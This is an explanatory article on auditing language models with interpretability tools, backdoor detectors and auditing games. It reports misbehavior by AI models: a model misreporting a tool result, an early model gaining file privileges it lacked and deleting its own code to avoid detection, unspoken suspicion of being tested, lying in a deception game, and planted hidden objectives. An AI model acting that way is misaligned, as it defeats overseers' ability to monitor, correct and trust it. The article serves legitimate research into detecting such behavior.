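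The researchers' tests on image classifiers are closer to Christiano's idea, because a backdoored image gets an ordinary label such as "airplane". They rated each defense on a scale where 0.5 means it achieves nothing and 1 means it works perfectly. When 5% of the training images had been tampered with, their method averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best alternative. At 0.1%, the ratings fell to 0.63 and 0.59. These are best-case results, since the researchers chose the cutoff that gave each detector its highest rating.

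The method also requires much more computation than checking activations, so Keenan and colleagues suggest first running a detector that needs less computation, then using theirs to confirm the inputs it flags. Their method needs trusted examples for which people can vouch for both the answer and the mechanism that produced it. Such examples may be hard to find, although the method still worked fairly well when up to 5% of the trusted set contained the backdoor trigger.

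### What an auditor learns from a flag

An anomaly flag identifies only an input. The auditor knows that the model processed it unusually, but not what was unusual or whether it matters. Other mismatches are more specific. When a label fails, the auditor knows which component to examine and which statement was wrong. A large reconstruction error at least identifies a layer and a token, and a failed scrubbing test identifies part of a hypothesis.

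For example, in an earlier version of the quirky models task, every normal question named Alice and every odd one named Bob. Detectors mostly scored higher on that version, probably because they could pick up on the unfamiliar name. An auditor would have seen the same flag whether the detector had responded to the faulty rule or only to the name.

There can also be too many flags to investigate one by one. Keenan and colleagues mention setting the cutoff so that 5% of trusted inputs exceed it. If an assistant answers a million ordinary messages a day, that could mean about 50,000 false alarms. Grouping the flags would help. When the researchers put two backdoors into one model, the inputs that triggered each backdoor formed separate clusters. An auditor could read a few inputs from each cluster and look for a common trigger, similar to how a labeling model uses a feature's excerpts.

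Some anomaly detectors do produce something that an auditor can interpret. Zhong and Raghunathan start with the weights of a model before and after fine-tuning. For each of two weight matrices per layer, they calculate the difference,

ΔW = W_after − W_before,

and extract the 20 output directions along which it has the largest effect. While the model runs, their system records the highest and lowest similarity between its activations and each direction, and flags any input that falls outside the previous range.

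If inputs arrive in random order, the chance that the nth input sets a new high or low for one direction is at most 2/n. For t directions, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so the rate is guaranteed to be at most about 1% after 256,000 inputs. In tests, the rate was below 1%, and the system flagged 93% to 100% of the inputs that triggered a backdoor.

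Zhong and Raghunathan also used the directions to study the instruction-tuned versions of OLMo, Qwen and Llama. They found signs of fine-tuning priorities that they believe nobody had documented, including emoji use, Chinese ideological content and writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney. They confirmed some of these by observing the models' behavior, and found related examples in OLMo's public fine-tuning data. But their method requires the weights from before fine-tuning, and can't reveal behaviors the model already had by then.

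## Tracing a lead to a behavior of the whole model

An anomaly flag or a failed label shows only that something inside a model is unexplained. To show that it matters, an auditor has to connect it to the whole model's behavior and, if possible, find the cause. Few published investigations do this, and several of those come from Anthropic, whose researchers used natural-language autoencoders (NLAs) to examine Claude models before release.

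A label describes one component across all inputs, whereas an NLA describes a layer's entire activation at a single token. An auditor can compare the NLA's description with the text the model is reading or writing at that token. If the description mentions Russian but the text is in English, the mismatch is a possible lead.

### How a natural-language autoencoder works

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built each NLA from two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation h in the slot where the numbers for a word would normally go, and writes an explanation z. The other, the reconstructor, reads z and tries to rebuild h without seeing it. The two train together to minimize

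loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the rebuilt activation and every h has length 1. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which rewards explanations that lead to a smaller error.

This loss doesn't require an explanation to be true or even readable, so a private code would work just as well. Some early runs produced garbled text while the reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore first trained both networks on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, then penalized the verbalizer for drifting too far from that style. Paraphrasing the finished explanations or translating them into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so the Claude NLAs probably don't rely on a code. But Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found private codes in all five standard training runs on small artificial models.

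The usual measure of quality is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − R(z)‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the reconstructor does no better than always predicting the average. The Claude NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8, so 20% to 40% of the variance remained unexplained. The missing part may contain information that the verbalizer left out, or that the reconstructor couldn't recover from the words. Each NLA also reads only one layer. The model may therefore represent deception even when an explanation doesn't mention it.

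An FVE of 0.7 doesn't mean 70% of the statements are true, either. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) shows that a true statement can earn no reward. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The explanation "east or west" rules out half the possibilities, but those two directions average to zero, so the reconstructor's lowest possible average error is 2 with or without it.

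### Replies in Russian

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, a distressed user wrote about drinking vodka at three in the morning while their mother slept in the next room, and the model replied in Russian.

The model's internals suggest that it connected the text with Russia before it processed the word "vodka", which would otherwise be the obvious explanation. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6, the safety report that accompanies the model, describes what the verbalizer wrote at each token. At "next", which comes before "vodka", the verbalizer wrote that "the text opens with Russian", and an SAE feature for Russia also became active. At "sitting", the verbalizer described broken English, "likely translated from Russian".

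The researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian. They then took five transcripts in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish, and searched their explanations for language names. In each transcript, the right language appeared in the explanations long before the model wrote any of it, and other foreign languages hardly ever appeared.

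This suggested a cause outside the prompts. If someone had translated foreign-language training prompts into English but left the answers in the original language, a model trained on these pairs would learn to detect faint signs of the user's "real" language and reply in it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues searched the fine-tuning data and found such pairs.

This is good evidence, because the hypothesis predicted an unusual defect that the researchers could look for without the NLA. Retraining the model without those pairs would test more directly whether they caused the behavior. The agreement between the verbalizer and the SAE feature is weaker evidence than it looks, since both are based on the model's activations and neither shows what produced the reply. The NLA helped explain the language switching, which was already visible in the output.

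### Invented details

The verbalizer's statement "The text opens with Russian" was false, because the whole prompt was in English, but it was useful because it reflected how the model was treating the user. An auditor has to distinguish errors like this from false statements that reveal nothing. For example, when Opus 4.6 read the first line of a rhyme about a carrot, the verbalizer quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text.

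Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that a statement is reliable by checking explanations of ordinary text against the text itself:

- **Themes were more reliable than details.** For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer correctly identified the subject but named a source that the passage didn't mention.
- **Repeated statements were more often true.** The researchers ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that true statements about the final token were more likely to appear at earlier tokens too.
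- **True statements mattered more to the reconstructor.** Deleting one usually increased the error more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to settle individual cases.

The repeated references to Russian pass the first two tests, but neighboring tokens share most of their context, so the verbalizer could repeat the same mistake at each one. All three findings also concern statements about the text. Nobody has shown that they hold for statements about the model's plans or suspicions, the statements an auditor most wants to check.

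Outside researchers tested the NLAs that Anthropic released for four open models. Lek and colleagues had a judge model split each explanation into separate claims, and the source text contradicted or did not support between 76% and 93% of them. The explanations still contained plenty of information about the text despite the invented details. Another judge, given only the explanation, could pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. The rate of unsupported claims also overstates the problem for an auditor, because a correct statement about what the model had inferred would count as unsupported if the text didn't contain it.

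More training doesn't reliably reduce false claims. Their rate stayed roughly flat as Anthropic's NLAs improved. When Lek and colleagues trained NLAs for three open models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased along with FVE.

Dingeto changed specific claims one at a time to test how much the reconstruction depends on them. For one released NLA, only about 2% of the changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. This is a lower bound, since the same kind of test often missed a topic that the activation was known to encode. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) used a reconstructor to choose between rival explanations of the same activation. This method picked the real explanation over one written for a different conversation in all 320 comparisons. When the rival differed only by one false claim, it picked correctly 60.2% of the time, which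 isn't clearly better than guessing with 35 comparisons. Good reconstruction therefore shows that an explanation has the right gist, but is weak evidence that any one detail is correct.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added 50 training steps in which a judge rewarded true claims and penalized false ones, which substantially improved the explanations' accuracy. When they used the judge throughout training, the explanations became vague. This training could also remove some of the errors that give auditors good leads. The judge compares claims with the text and its likely continuations, so it would probably penalize "the text opens with Russian".

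### A misreported tool result

In automated tests, Opus 4.6 sometimes misreported what a tool had returned. In one test, a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model told the user 491 and didn't mention the conflict.

Anthropic's researchers found active SAE features related to bugs and deception, and investigated whether the model had intended to mislead the user. The NLA explanations suggested instead that the model had already worked out 491 while reading the problem, and used that answer rather than the tool's. The explanations did not mention deception until the model was giving the wrong report.

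To check this, the researchers computed an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributes to a particular output. An "ends in 91" feature was active on the original problem, and an "ends in 92" feature was active on the tool's result. Both influenced the reply, the first more strongly. The wrong report therefore probably came from competition between the two answers, with no plan to deceive.

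The deception features became active after the model had given its answer, and the verbalizer then described a "deceptive response". The researchers also had the model write the user's next message, and it produced replies such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" They concluded that the model registered the discrepancy after answering. These replies are fairly weak evidence, because users also question correct answers. A comparison with transcripts in which the tool really returned 491 would help.

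The two accounts differ in the order of events. A plan to deceive should appear before the false report, while recognition of a mistake can come after it. But finding no earlier signal doesn't rule out a plan, because an NLA can miss information or read the wrong layer.

In another case, the internals made a model's behavior look worse. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview lacked permission to edit some files, so it put code that would run with higher privileges in a configuration file and made the code delete itself afterward. A comment in the code gave the innocent reason of keeping later file comparisons clean. Anthropic reports that the verbalizer described this step as a "cleanup to avoid detection" and that features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active. The disagreement between the comment and the internals is a serious lead, but the model had already called its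 approach "sneaky" in writing, so the verbalizer's description may have been an elaboration of a motive partly visible in the transcript.

### Editing an explanation to test it

An auditor can also use the reconstructor to test whether an explanation describes something that affects the output. The auditor edits the explanation, reconstructs an activation from each version, and subtracts:

Δ = R(edited explanation) − R(original explanation)

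The auditor then steers with this difference, scaled relative to the size of the model's activation, to push the model toward the edited version.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on the rhyme about the carrot. At the end of the first line, the explanations suggested that Opus 4.6 was planning to end the next line with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit words in the explanations to mouse words, and with enough steering the model stopped using "rabbit" and often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". This worked only about half the time, and some of the results were odd.

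This test has a weakness, because adding a vector made from the word "mouse" might simply make "mouse" more likely. In a second experiment that avoided this problem, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and didn't mention the reward. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the explanation and steered with the difference between the two versions, the model gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector of the same kind. The edit didn't mention odd numbers as the answer, so it must have acted on something earlier in the process.

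The researchers took this as evidence that the explanation had captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, prefer a weaker reading, in which the vector may work like an added instruction that even numbers are penalized, and the model would respond to that whatever it had represented before. The experiment does show that the edited state can change the model's choice, but small changes to the prompt also altered its answers, and the result didn't seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

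### Unspoken suspicion of being tested

Safety tests are less informative if a model behaves differently when it detects a test. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair. Opus 4.6 did not blackmail the engineer, and in one transcript its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But the verbalizer's output included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

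To measure how common this is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each transcript and had a judge model read the explanations for them. They flagged the transcript if at least one of the 50 explanations indicated a test. The first two rates below and the rate for ordinary Claude.ai use come from Anthropic's summary of the research, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026).

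| Transcripts from Opus 4.6 | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| Test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Internal use of Claude Code, a coding assistant | 4% (2 of 50) |
| Ordinary Claude.ai use | Under 1% |

More than 5% of transcripts were flagged on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested. Both of the flagged Claude Code transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations.

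The percentages depend heavily on the choice of 50 tokens per transcript. If each explanation independently had only a 0.6% chance of indicating a test, the researchers would flag about 26% of transcripts. With 200 tokens, they would flag about 70%. They warn against reading 26% as the probability that the model thinks it is in a test, and recommend using the rates only for comparisons.

The method also misses cases. On the blackmail test, the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than the model's own written statements did. Even tokens next to a written statement about being tested had explanations that didn't mention testing.

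The researchers could not directly check what the model believed, so they tested whether the rates changed as expected. On all six evaluations they tried, steering the model toward a representation of being tested raised the rate, and steering it away lowered the rate. Rewriting prompts to be more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations, though several differences were within the noise.

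Šekrst and Geld argue that these checks show only that some internal state differs between tests and real use. A state that represents artificial-sounding prompts or the format of a benchmark would differ in the same way without being a belief about being tested. This objection is hard to answer for SWE-bench, where the verbalizer sometimes named the benchmark, because a model can recognize a familiar format without drawing any conclusion about its situation.

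Later work on Mythos Preview gives mixed support. Anthropic found signs of suspicion in 7.6% of the model's turns during automated audits, mostly unspoken, and in about 0.3% of turns in Claude Code. A separate probe for test awareness agreed only weakly with the verbalizer. When the researchers suppressed representations of being tested or monitored in an earlier version, the model cooperated somewhat more with harmful system prompts and misuse, but its tendency toward deception and self-preservation changed little. These representations therefore seem to affect some of the model's behavior, whether or not "belief" is the right word for them. For Mythos 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic again reported significant test awareness that the model didn't always put into words.

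Researchers can get around the missing ground truth by testing explanations against observable behavior. Bazzani and Mossing gave the open model Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions in which a mark had always indicated the right answer, then put the mark on a wrong answer. The mark had misled the model if it chose the marked answer but answered correctly without the mark. A judge then tried to identify those cases from the NLA's explanations. The judge's performance stopped improving early in the NLA's training, and in the CHIVE comparison, NLAs didn't help predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behavior. An NLA's statements about why a model did something therefore deserve less trust than its statements about what the model was reading.

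### When "deception" features stay silent

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma et al., 2025; on the AAAI 2026 program) tested whether an auditor could skip free-text explanations and monitor features with worrying labels instead. The test used a game based on the board game Secret Hitler, in which the model secretly leads one faction. In the sixth round, the other players demand to know which side the model is on, and an honest answer will probably lose it the game. All 38 models tested lied at least once.

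The researchers then examined Gemma 2 with published SAEs. Features labeled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" were inactive in most of the lies. Only a feature for secrecy in interactions was reliably active. In Llama 3.3 70B, they turned more than 100 deception-related features up or down, and the model kept lying. The same method could stop the model from mentioning bananas, so it worked for some topics.

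These missing activations show that the labels are poor predictors of this kind of lying. A likely reason is that the labels came from texts about deception, such as stories of betrayal, and a model can lie without writing about deception. An auditor could test this by comparing how strongly the features activate on stories about liars and on false statements that never mention lying.

DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary. They ran between 2 and 30 trials per model. The prompt also told the model to play "ruthlessly to win", so the lies may be closer to acting than to deceiving a real user. They also found that unlabeled feature activations separated responses that carried out an insider trade from refusals. But the most distinctive features concerned securities regulation and trading code, so they may have tracked the trade rather than dishonesty.

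Deception features can work better in other settings. *Among Us*, a study of another deception game, found two SAE features that detected deception well, although steering with them didn't reduce lying. Deception features also became active in Opus 4.6 after the misreported tool result. An auditor can therefore use an active deception feature as a lead, but shouldn't treat an inactive one as evidence of honesty.

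### A checklist for claiming that a lead explains a behavior

1. **Document the behavior from the outputs alone.** Record how often it occurs, and collect similar transcripts in which it doesn't.
2. **Write down the hypothesis and at least one rival.** State what each predicts about when the internal signal should appear.
3. **Check the timing.** A signal that appears only after the behavior can't have caused it.
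4. **Look for the signal in several explanations and at several tokens.** Rely on the theme, and check whether the model could have picked it up directly from the text.
5. **Use a second method that could prove the first one wrong.** At least one check should involve changing the prompt, intervening on the model or examining its training data.
6. **Change the suspected cause and see whether the behavior changes.** Compare the result with a control, such as an unrelated edit or a random vector of the same size.
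7. **Trace the cause back to training if possible.** If suspicious data turn up, retrain a smaller model or an earlier version without them.
8. **Repeat the test on new transcripts.** Report how many cases the explanation accounts for and how many it doesn't.
9. **Claim only what the checks distinguish.** If they can't separate a belief about being tested from recognition of a benchmark's format, report a state that differs between tests and ordinary use.

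## Comparing the approach with red-teaming

Red-teaming and mismatch hunting are both searches for counterexamples. A red-teamer tests a claim about the whole model, such as "this assistant answers urgent complaints promptly", by looking for an input that makes it false. An auditor hunting for mismatches does the same with a claim about one component, such as "this neuron responds to days of the week". Red-teamers and auditors also share many techniques. Both write variations on a text, keep the ones that almost produce a counterexample, and use a language model for most of the work.

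The two approaches differ in what a successful search finds. If a red-teamer gets the assistant to put off an urgent complaint, the transcript already shows bad behavior, and the developers can start fixing it. An auditor who finds that the "days of the week" neuron is active on "office hours" has not yet found any bad behavior, and most mismatches of this kind won't lead to any.

Red-teaming has a different weakness. Someone has to try the right kind of input and recognize the output as bad. Suppose the assistant postpones complaints only when the customer mentions a weekday. A red-teamer could send hundreds of complaints that don't mention a weekday and see only normal replies. An auditor who ablated the neuron on ordinary email might notice its effect without writing a single complaint. Mismatch hunting is therefore worth the extra effort only if it leads auditors to behaviors that red-teamers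 wouldn't think to provoke.

### Unknown unknowns in classifiers

An unknown unknown is an error or behavior that no one thought to test for. Research on classifiers uses a narrower, more easily measured definition, in which the classifier is confident and wrong. If the classifier is wrong but unsure, the error is a known unknown, and developers can find it by checking low-confidence predictions.

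In 2011, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, in *Beat the Machine*, described a classifier that kept advertisements off web pages containing hate speech. They estimated that fewer than one page in 1,000 contains any. If the classifier misses 5% of those pages, someone reading random pages would have to read about

1 / (0.001 × 0.05) = 20,000

to find one miss, and would come across about 1,000 harmless pages that the classifier had wrongly flagged.

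The researchers instead paid people to find pages that the classifier would mislabel. At first, workers mostly submitted harmless pages that it had wrongly flagged, because these were easier to find. The researchers then split the task by type of error and based the payment on the classifier's confidence, from very little for a low-confidence error up to 50 cents for a high-confidence one.

The classifier mislabeled 27% of the pages that workers submitted for the hate speech task. When checkers inspected a random sample spread evenly over the classifier's confidence scores, they found errors in 9%. For a second classifier, which detected adult content, the figures were just over 25% and 16%. These comparisons are biased in the workers' favor, because workers saw the classifier's label before submitting a page and could discard pages it had labeled correctly. But the classifier was completely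 confident in about a quarter of the errors the workers found, and the random sample contained few such errors.

The two searches also found different errors, so neither could replace the other. A model trained on pages the workers had found could classify other pages they had found, so these errors had something in common. But the same model did poorly on the errors from the random sample, and a model trained on the random sample did poorly on the workers' pages.

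Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, automated the choice of where to look. In one experiment, they trained a classifier on pictures of black dogs and of cats that weren't black. It could separate these by color alone, so it was likely to label a white dog a cat with high confidence. Their method sorts the confident predictions into groups of similar inputs, then repeatedly picks a group, draws one input from it and asks a person for the right answer. It picks the group with the highest score:

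score = average payoff in the group + √(2 ln N / n)

Here n is the number of checks in the group so far and N is the total for all groups. Finding an unknown unknown scores 1, minus a small penalty for the check. The square root is large for groups with few checks, so the method keeps returning to them until there is enough evidence to stop. It also gives old results less weight as a group runs out of unchecked inputs.

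On the cat and dog pictures, the method often checked white dogs and brown dogs but mostly ignored white cats, which the classifier had seen in training. On three of four datasets, it came closer than any rival rule to the payoff from always choosing the best group. On the fourth, a rival did slightly better. The method works only if errors cluster in certain groups and the available information is enough to tell those groups apart. It also needs someone to supply the right answer, which is easy for cats and dogs but harder for an assistant's open-ended replies.

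*A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* (2019) comes closer to mismatch hunting. The method learns simple rules that approximate how a classifier makes its confident predictions. A worker then sees one of the rules and tries to find a case where it leads to a wrong answer. The worker uses the rule to decide where to look, as one would use a component's label in mismatch hunting. But these rules describe the whole classifier rather than one component, so a successful counterexample is already an error.

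### Auditing games

Nobody has a complete list of a language model's unknown unknowns, so to compare search methods, researchers usually deliberately train a hidden behavior into a model. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) introduced the auditing game, in which auditors look for such a behavior. The researchers first taught a model about errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors, and it also exploited others that the training had never rewarded.

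Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. Three of them found the objective. Their techniques included SAEs, attacks on the model's behavior and searches of the training data, so the result doesn't show how much the SAEs contributed.

People can't play the same game twice, because they already know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced them with an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, which could start afresh every time. The researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering the user, favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions and faking solutions to impossible programming problems. There were four versions for each behavior, because the researchers instilled it with either example conversations or invented documents that described it,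 and then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess.

The agent could always chat with the model, and in most tests it had one other tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran each combination of model and tool 16 times.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.5% |
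| Text completion with a helper | The model continues raw text, without the usual chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper | The model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper | The tool fixes the first words of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | The agent writes every input itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri | The agent reads transcripts from an automated red-teaming system | 30.9% |
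| Steering toward honesty | The agent sees each reply with and without the steering | 22.3% |

Three tools that need no access to the tested model's internals had the highest success rates of all when used with the helper, another language model that writes many varied inputs at once. But text completion's 58.0% success rate depends heavily on how the researchers instilled the behaviors. The rate was 86.6% and 82.6% for the two sets of models trained on documents, which implies about 31% for the models trained on conversations. For the hardest set, trained on conversations and then more strictly against confessing, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

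SAEs helped little on any set of models. With the five tools that read or changed activations, the agent's success rate averaged 46.9% on the easiest set, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models trained more strictly not to confess, its success rate with these tools was 3.5 to 3.8 points lower than with chat alone.

SAEs did help with one model, which was skeptical of proposals to regulate AI. With chat alone, the agent identified this behavior in 1 of 16 runs. With an SAE it succeeded in 8, because features for AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. However, with each of two prompting tools, it succeeded in 15.

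None of the activation-based tools helped with models that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. User sampling with a helper solved that case in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the version. When the model had to write users' messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then tested how the model treated people from different companies.

AuditBench shows that an agent gains little from reading SAE labels, but it doesn't directly test whether a list of mismatches would help. Its SAE tool listed the 50 strongest features at each token of 50 generic prompts, after discarding tokens whose features had no common theme. This filter may have removed some of the features that a mismatch hunter would look for, since those are the ones that don't belong with the others.

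### Red-teaming with Petri

Petri turns short written instructions into long conversations with a model and scores the results. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues ran Petri on each model with 106 of its standard instructions, then gave the agent the 50 transcripts with the highest scores for concerning or bizarre behavior.

The transcripts helped the agent find some behaviors but distracted it from others. In 41 of 64 runs, it identified models that defer to users who are wrong, compared with 17 when it relied on chat. For models that withhold information to protect animals, it succeeded in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 when it relied on chat. Even automated red-teaming is limited by what its designers thought to test. Many of Petri's standard instructions, for example, set up opportunities for high-stakes sabotage, which has little to do with most of these behaviors.

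### When the agent has the evidence but misses the behavior

Sheshadri and colleagues found that their tools often produced evidence of the hidden behavior, but the agent didn't always use it well. They call this problem the tool-to-agent gap.

The agent never tried text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it without a helper. When the agent could prefill the model's responses, it often chose opening words the model would probably have used anyway. The helper fixed much of this by automatically trying many varied inputs.

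Other tools distracted the agent. When given Petri's transcripts, it questioned the model about a third as often, and many of its questions were about ideas from the transcripts, such as self-preservation. Steering toward honesty made models report faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

In some runs the agent saw good evidence and failed to draw the right conclusion. For the model that faked programming solutions, the SAE listed a feature for "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". That was close to the answer, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested whether the model was writing solutions that worked only on the test cases. The agent also misread evidence from outputs. One model became more and more cheerful as a conversation went on, and Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent took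 it for flattery.

Auditors who look for mismatches between explanations and behavior will probably have the same problem, because a mismatch is usually harder to interpret than a transcript. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, though, and Sheshadri and colleagues suggest the gap may narrow as agents improve.

### Audits in which reading activations helped

Activation oracles have done better in audits of models that keep secrets. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned a copy of the model under study to answer questions about activations. An auditor runs the suspect model on a prompt, saves its activations and inserts them into the oracle's prompt at placeholder tokens. Each activation v is scaled to match the oracle's own activation h and then added to it:

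h_new = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The auditor then asks a question in ordinary language, such as "What is the secret word?" The oracle learned from about a million examples of answering questions about system prompts, classifying texts, and predicting the words before or after a passage. None involved a fine-tuned suspect.

In one test, 20 models had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. In another test, models followed encoded instructions without revealing them, and the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier internals-based method. But on one of the three secret-keeping tasks, the oracle did worse than the best method that used only outputs, which was to have the model finish a user's message beginning "The secret is".

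The researchers warn that the oracle often guesses wrong and can't express uncertainty. Its success rate is 21%, and an auditor who doesn't know the secret can't tell which answers are right. Each answer is therefore a lead to check, for example by testing whether the suspected word changes the hints the model gives.

NLAs, which describe an activation in free text, helped with a harder task. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an agent audit a model based on the one from the first auditing game. Its training included documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. To succeed, the agent had to discover that the model had learned these were documented biases, and noticing chocolate in its recipes wasn't enough.

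Agents with an NLA but no access to the training data found this cause in 12% of runs, according to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*. Agents with only conversation or SAEs almost never found it. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then ran the NLA on the response. The NLA's description mentioned "known reward model biases", although the recipe did not mention them.

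The NLA helped by connecting behaviors that were already visible in the outputs, but it didn't significantly increase the number of biases the agents found. It also worked only at the right layer, since NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but never reward models. When agents could search only the part of the training data that contained the invented study, they did well without an NLA, and adding one didn't help.

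The researchers had changed the scoring rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, after deciding that the earlier rules undervalued it. The change is reasonable, but it may have favored the NLA.

### CHIVE: behaviors that nobody planted

A planted behavior may be easier or harder to find than one that arises by accident. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, therefore built a system called CHIVE, which collects unplanned behaviors and tests what causes them. It has four steps:

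1. **Sample.** Run a model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collect 30 responses to each.
2. **Screen.** Have Claude Opus 4.6 read the responses and flag unexpected behaviors that occur in at least 30% of them.
3. **Investigate.** Have an agent edit the prompt, collect another 30 responses and measure how often the behavior still occurs. The agent usually does this 10 to 15 times, with different edits.
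4. **Verify.** Have a separate judge decide how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

One of these behaviors was a mistake by Google's Gemma 3 27B. A user had asked it to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min". With the inputs 10 and 2, the rounded number is from 0 to 9, so the result is between 2 and 11. Gemma claimed that it was between 2 and 9 because the names "max" and "min" had misled it. It made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

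The researchers used these experiments to test whether tools that read activations help explain behavior. A second model read the transcript and a proposed edit, such as renaming the inputs, and estimated the probability that the edit would substantially change how often the behavior occurred. In some tests, it could also make up to five requests to an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE. The table gives AUROCs for 1,294 proposed edits to Gemma's prompts. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

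| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the three models, and two of the tools made Gemini considerably worse. The researchers got the same result for a second target model, Qwen3-8B, and when they allowed more or fewer requests. They also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve how the predictor used the tools, without success. A weak agent therefore can't fully explain the disappointing results in AuditBench.

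The tools produced relevant information, usually mentioning both the behavior and the part of the prompt that mattered, but a reader could already see both in the transcript. Their output hardly ever described one as causing the other. The NLA explicitly described the causal link for only three of the 479 edits that changed the behavior. Weaker hints appeared for 47% of these edits, but also for 30% of edits that had no effect. Adding the hints to the transcript raised the AUROC by only 0.001.

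The descriptions could also mislead the predictor. In one case, a user asked about streamers' goals on the website Twitch without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up "xqc". It had copied the name from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had chosen one from memory and that changing the default would make no difference. When the predictor saw only the transcript, it had leaned toward the right answer.

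### Could someone have guessed the cause without the tool?

Supporters often argue that NLAs are best at suggesting hypotheses, which other methods can then check. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on four investigations from the original NLA paper, including the one into Opus 4.6's replies in Russian. They described each behavior to two older Claude models without revealing the cause and asked for five possible explanations. For every behavior, the right cause was among the first three suggestions at least 60% of the time. For the Russian replies, Opus 4.1 suggested the faulty training data in all ten attempts and Opus 4.5 in six.

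An auditor could therefore have thought of these causes without an NLA. But the test somewhat favors the older models, because the researchers knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions. An auditor with five plausible explanations also has to choose which to investigate first, and the repeated mentions of Russian could have helped with that choice. The test doesn't cover behaviors that no one has noticed, because each description began with one that someone had already seen.

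### Why planted behaviors may be easier to find

The same tools had helped in earlier audits of planted behaviors. Karvonen and colleagues suggest they helped because narrow fine-tuning leaves concepts unrelated to the prompt in a model's activations. For the models with secret words, a successful strategy is to look at the token where the assistant's reply begins and flag any active concept that appears nowhere in the conversation. This is a form of mismatch hunting, because a "moon" feature that is active in a conversation that never mentions the moon is an unpredicted activation.

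Natural behaviors didn't produce such obvious anomalies in the CHIVE study. Their causes were ordinary parts of the prompt, like the names "max" and "min". A feature labeled "minimum and maximum values" would be active on those names, as expected from its label, so an auditor looking for mismatches would find none there, even though Gemma got the arithmetic wrong.

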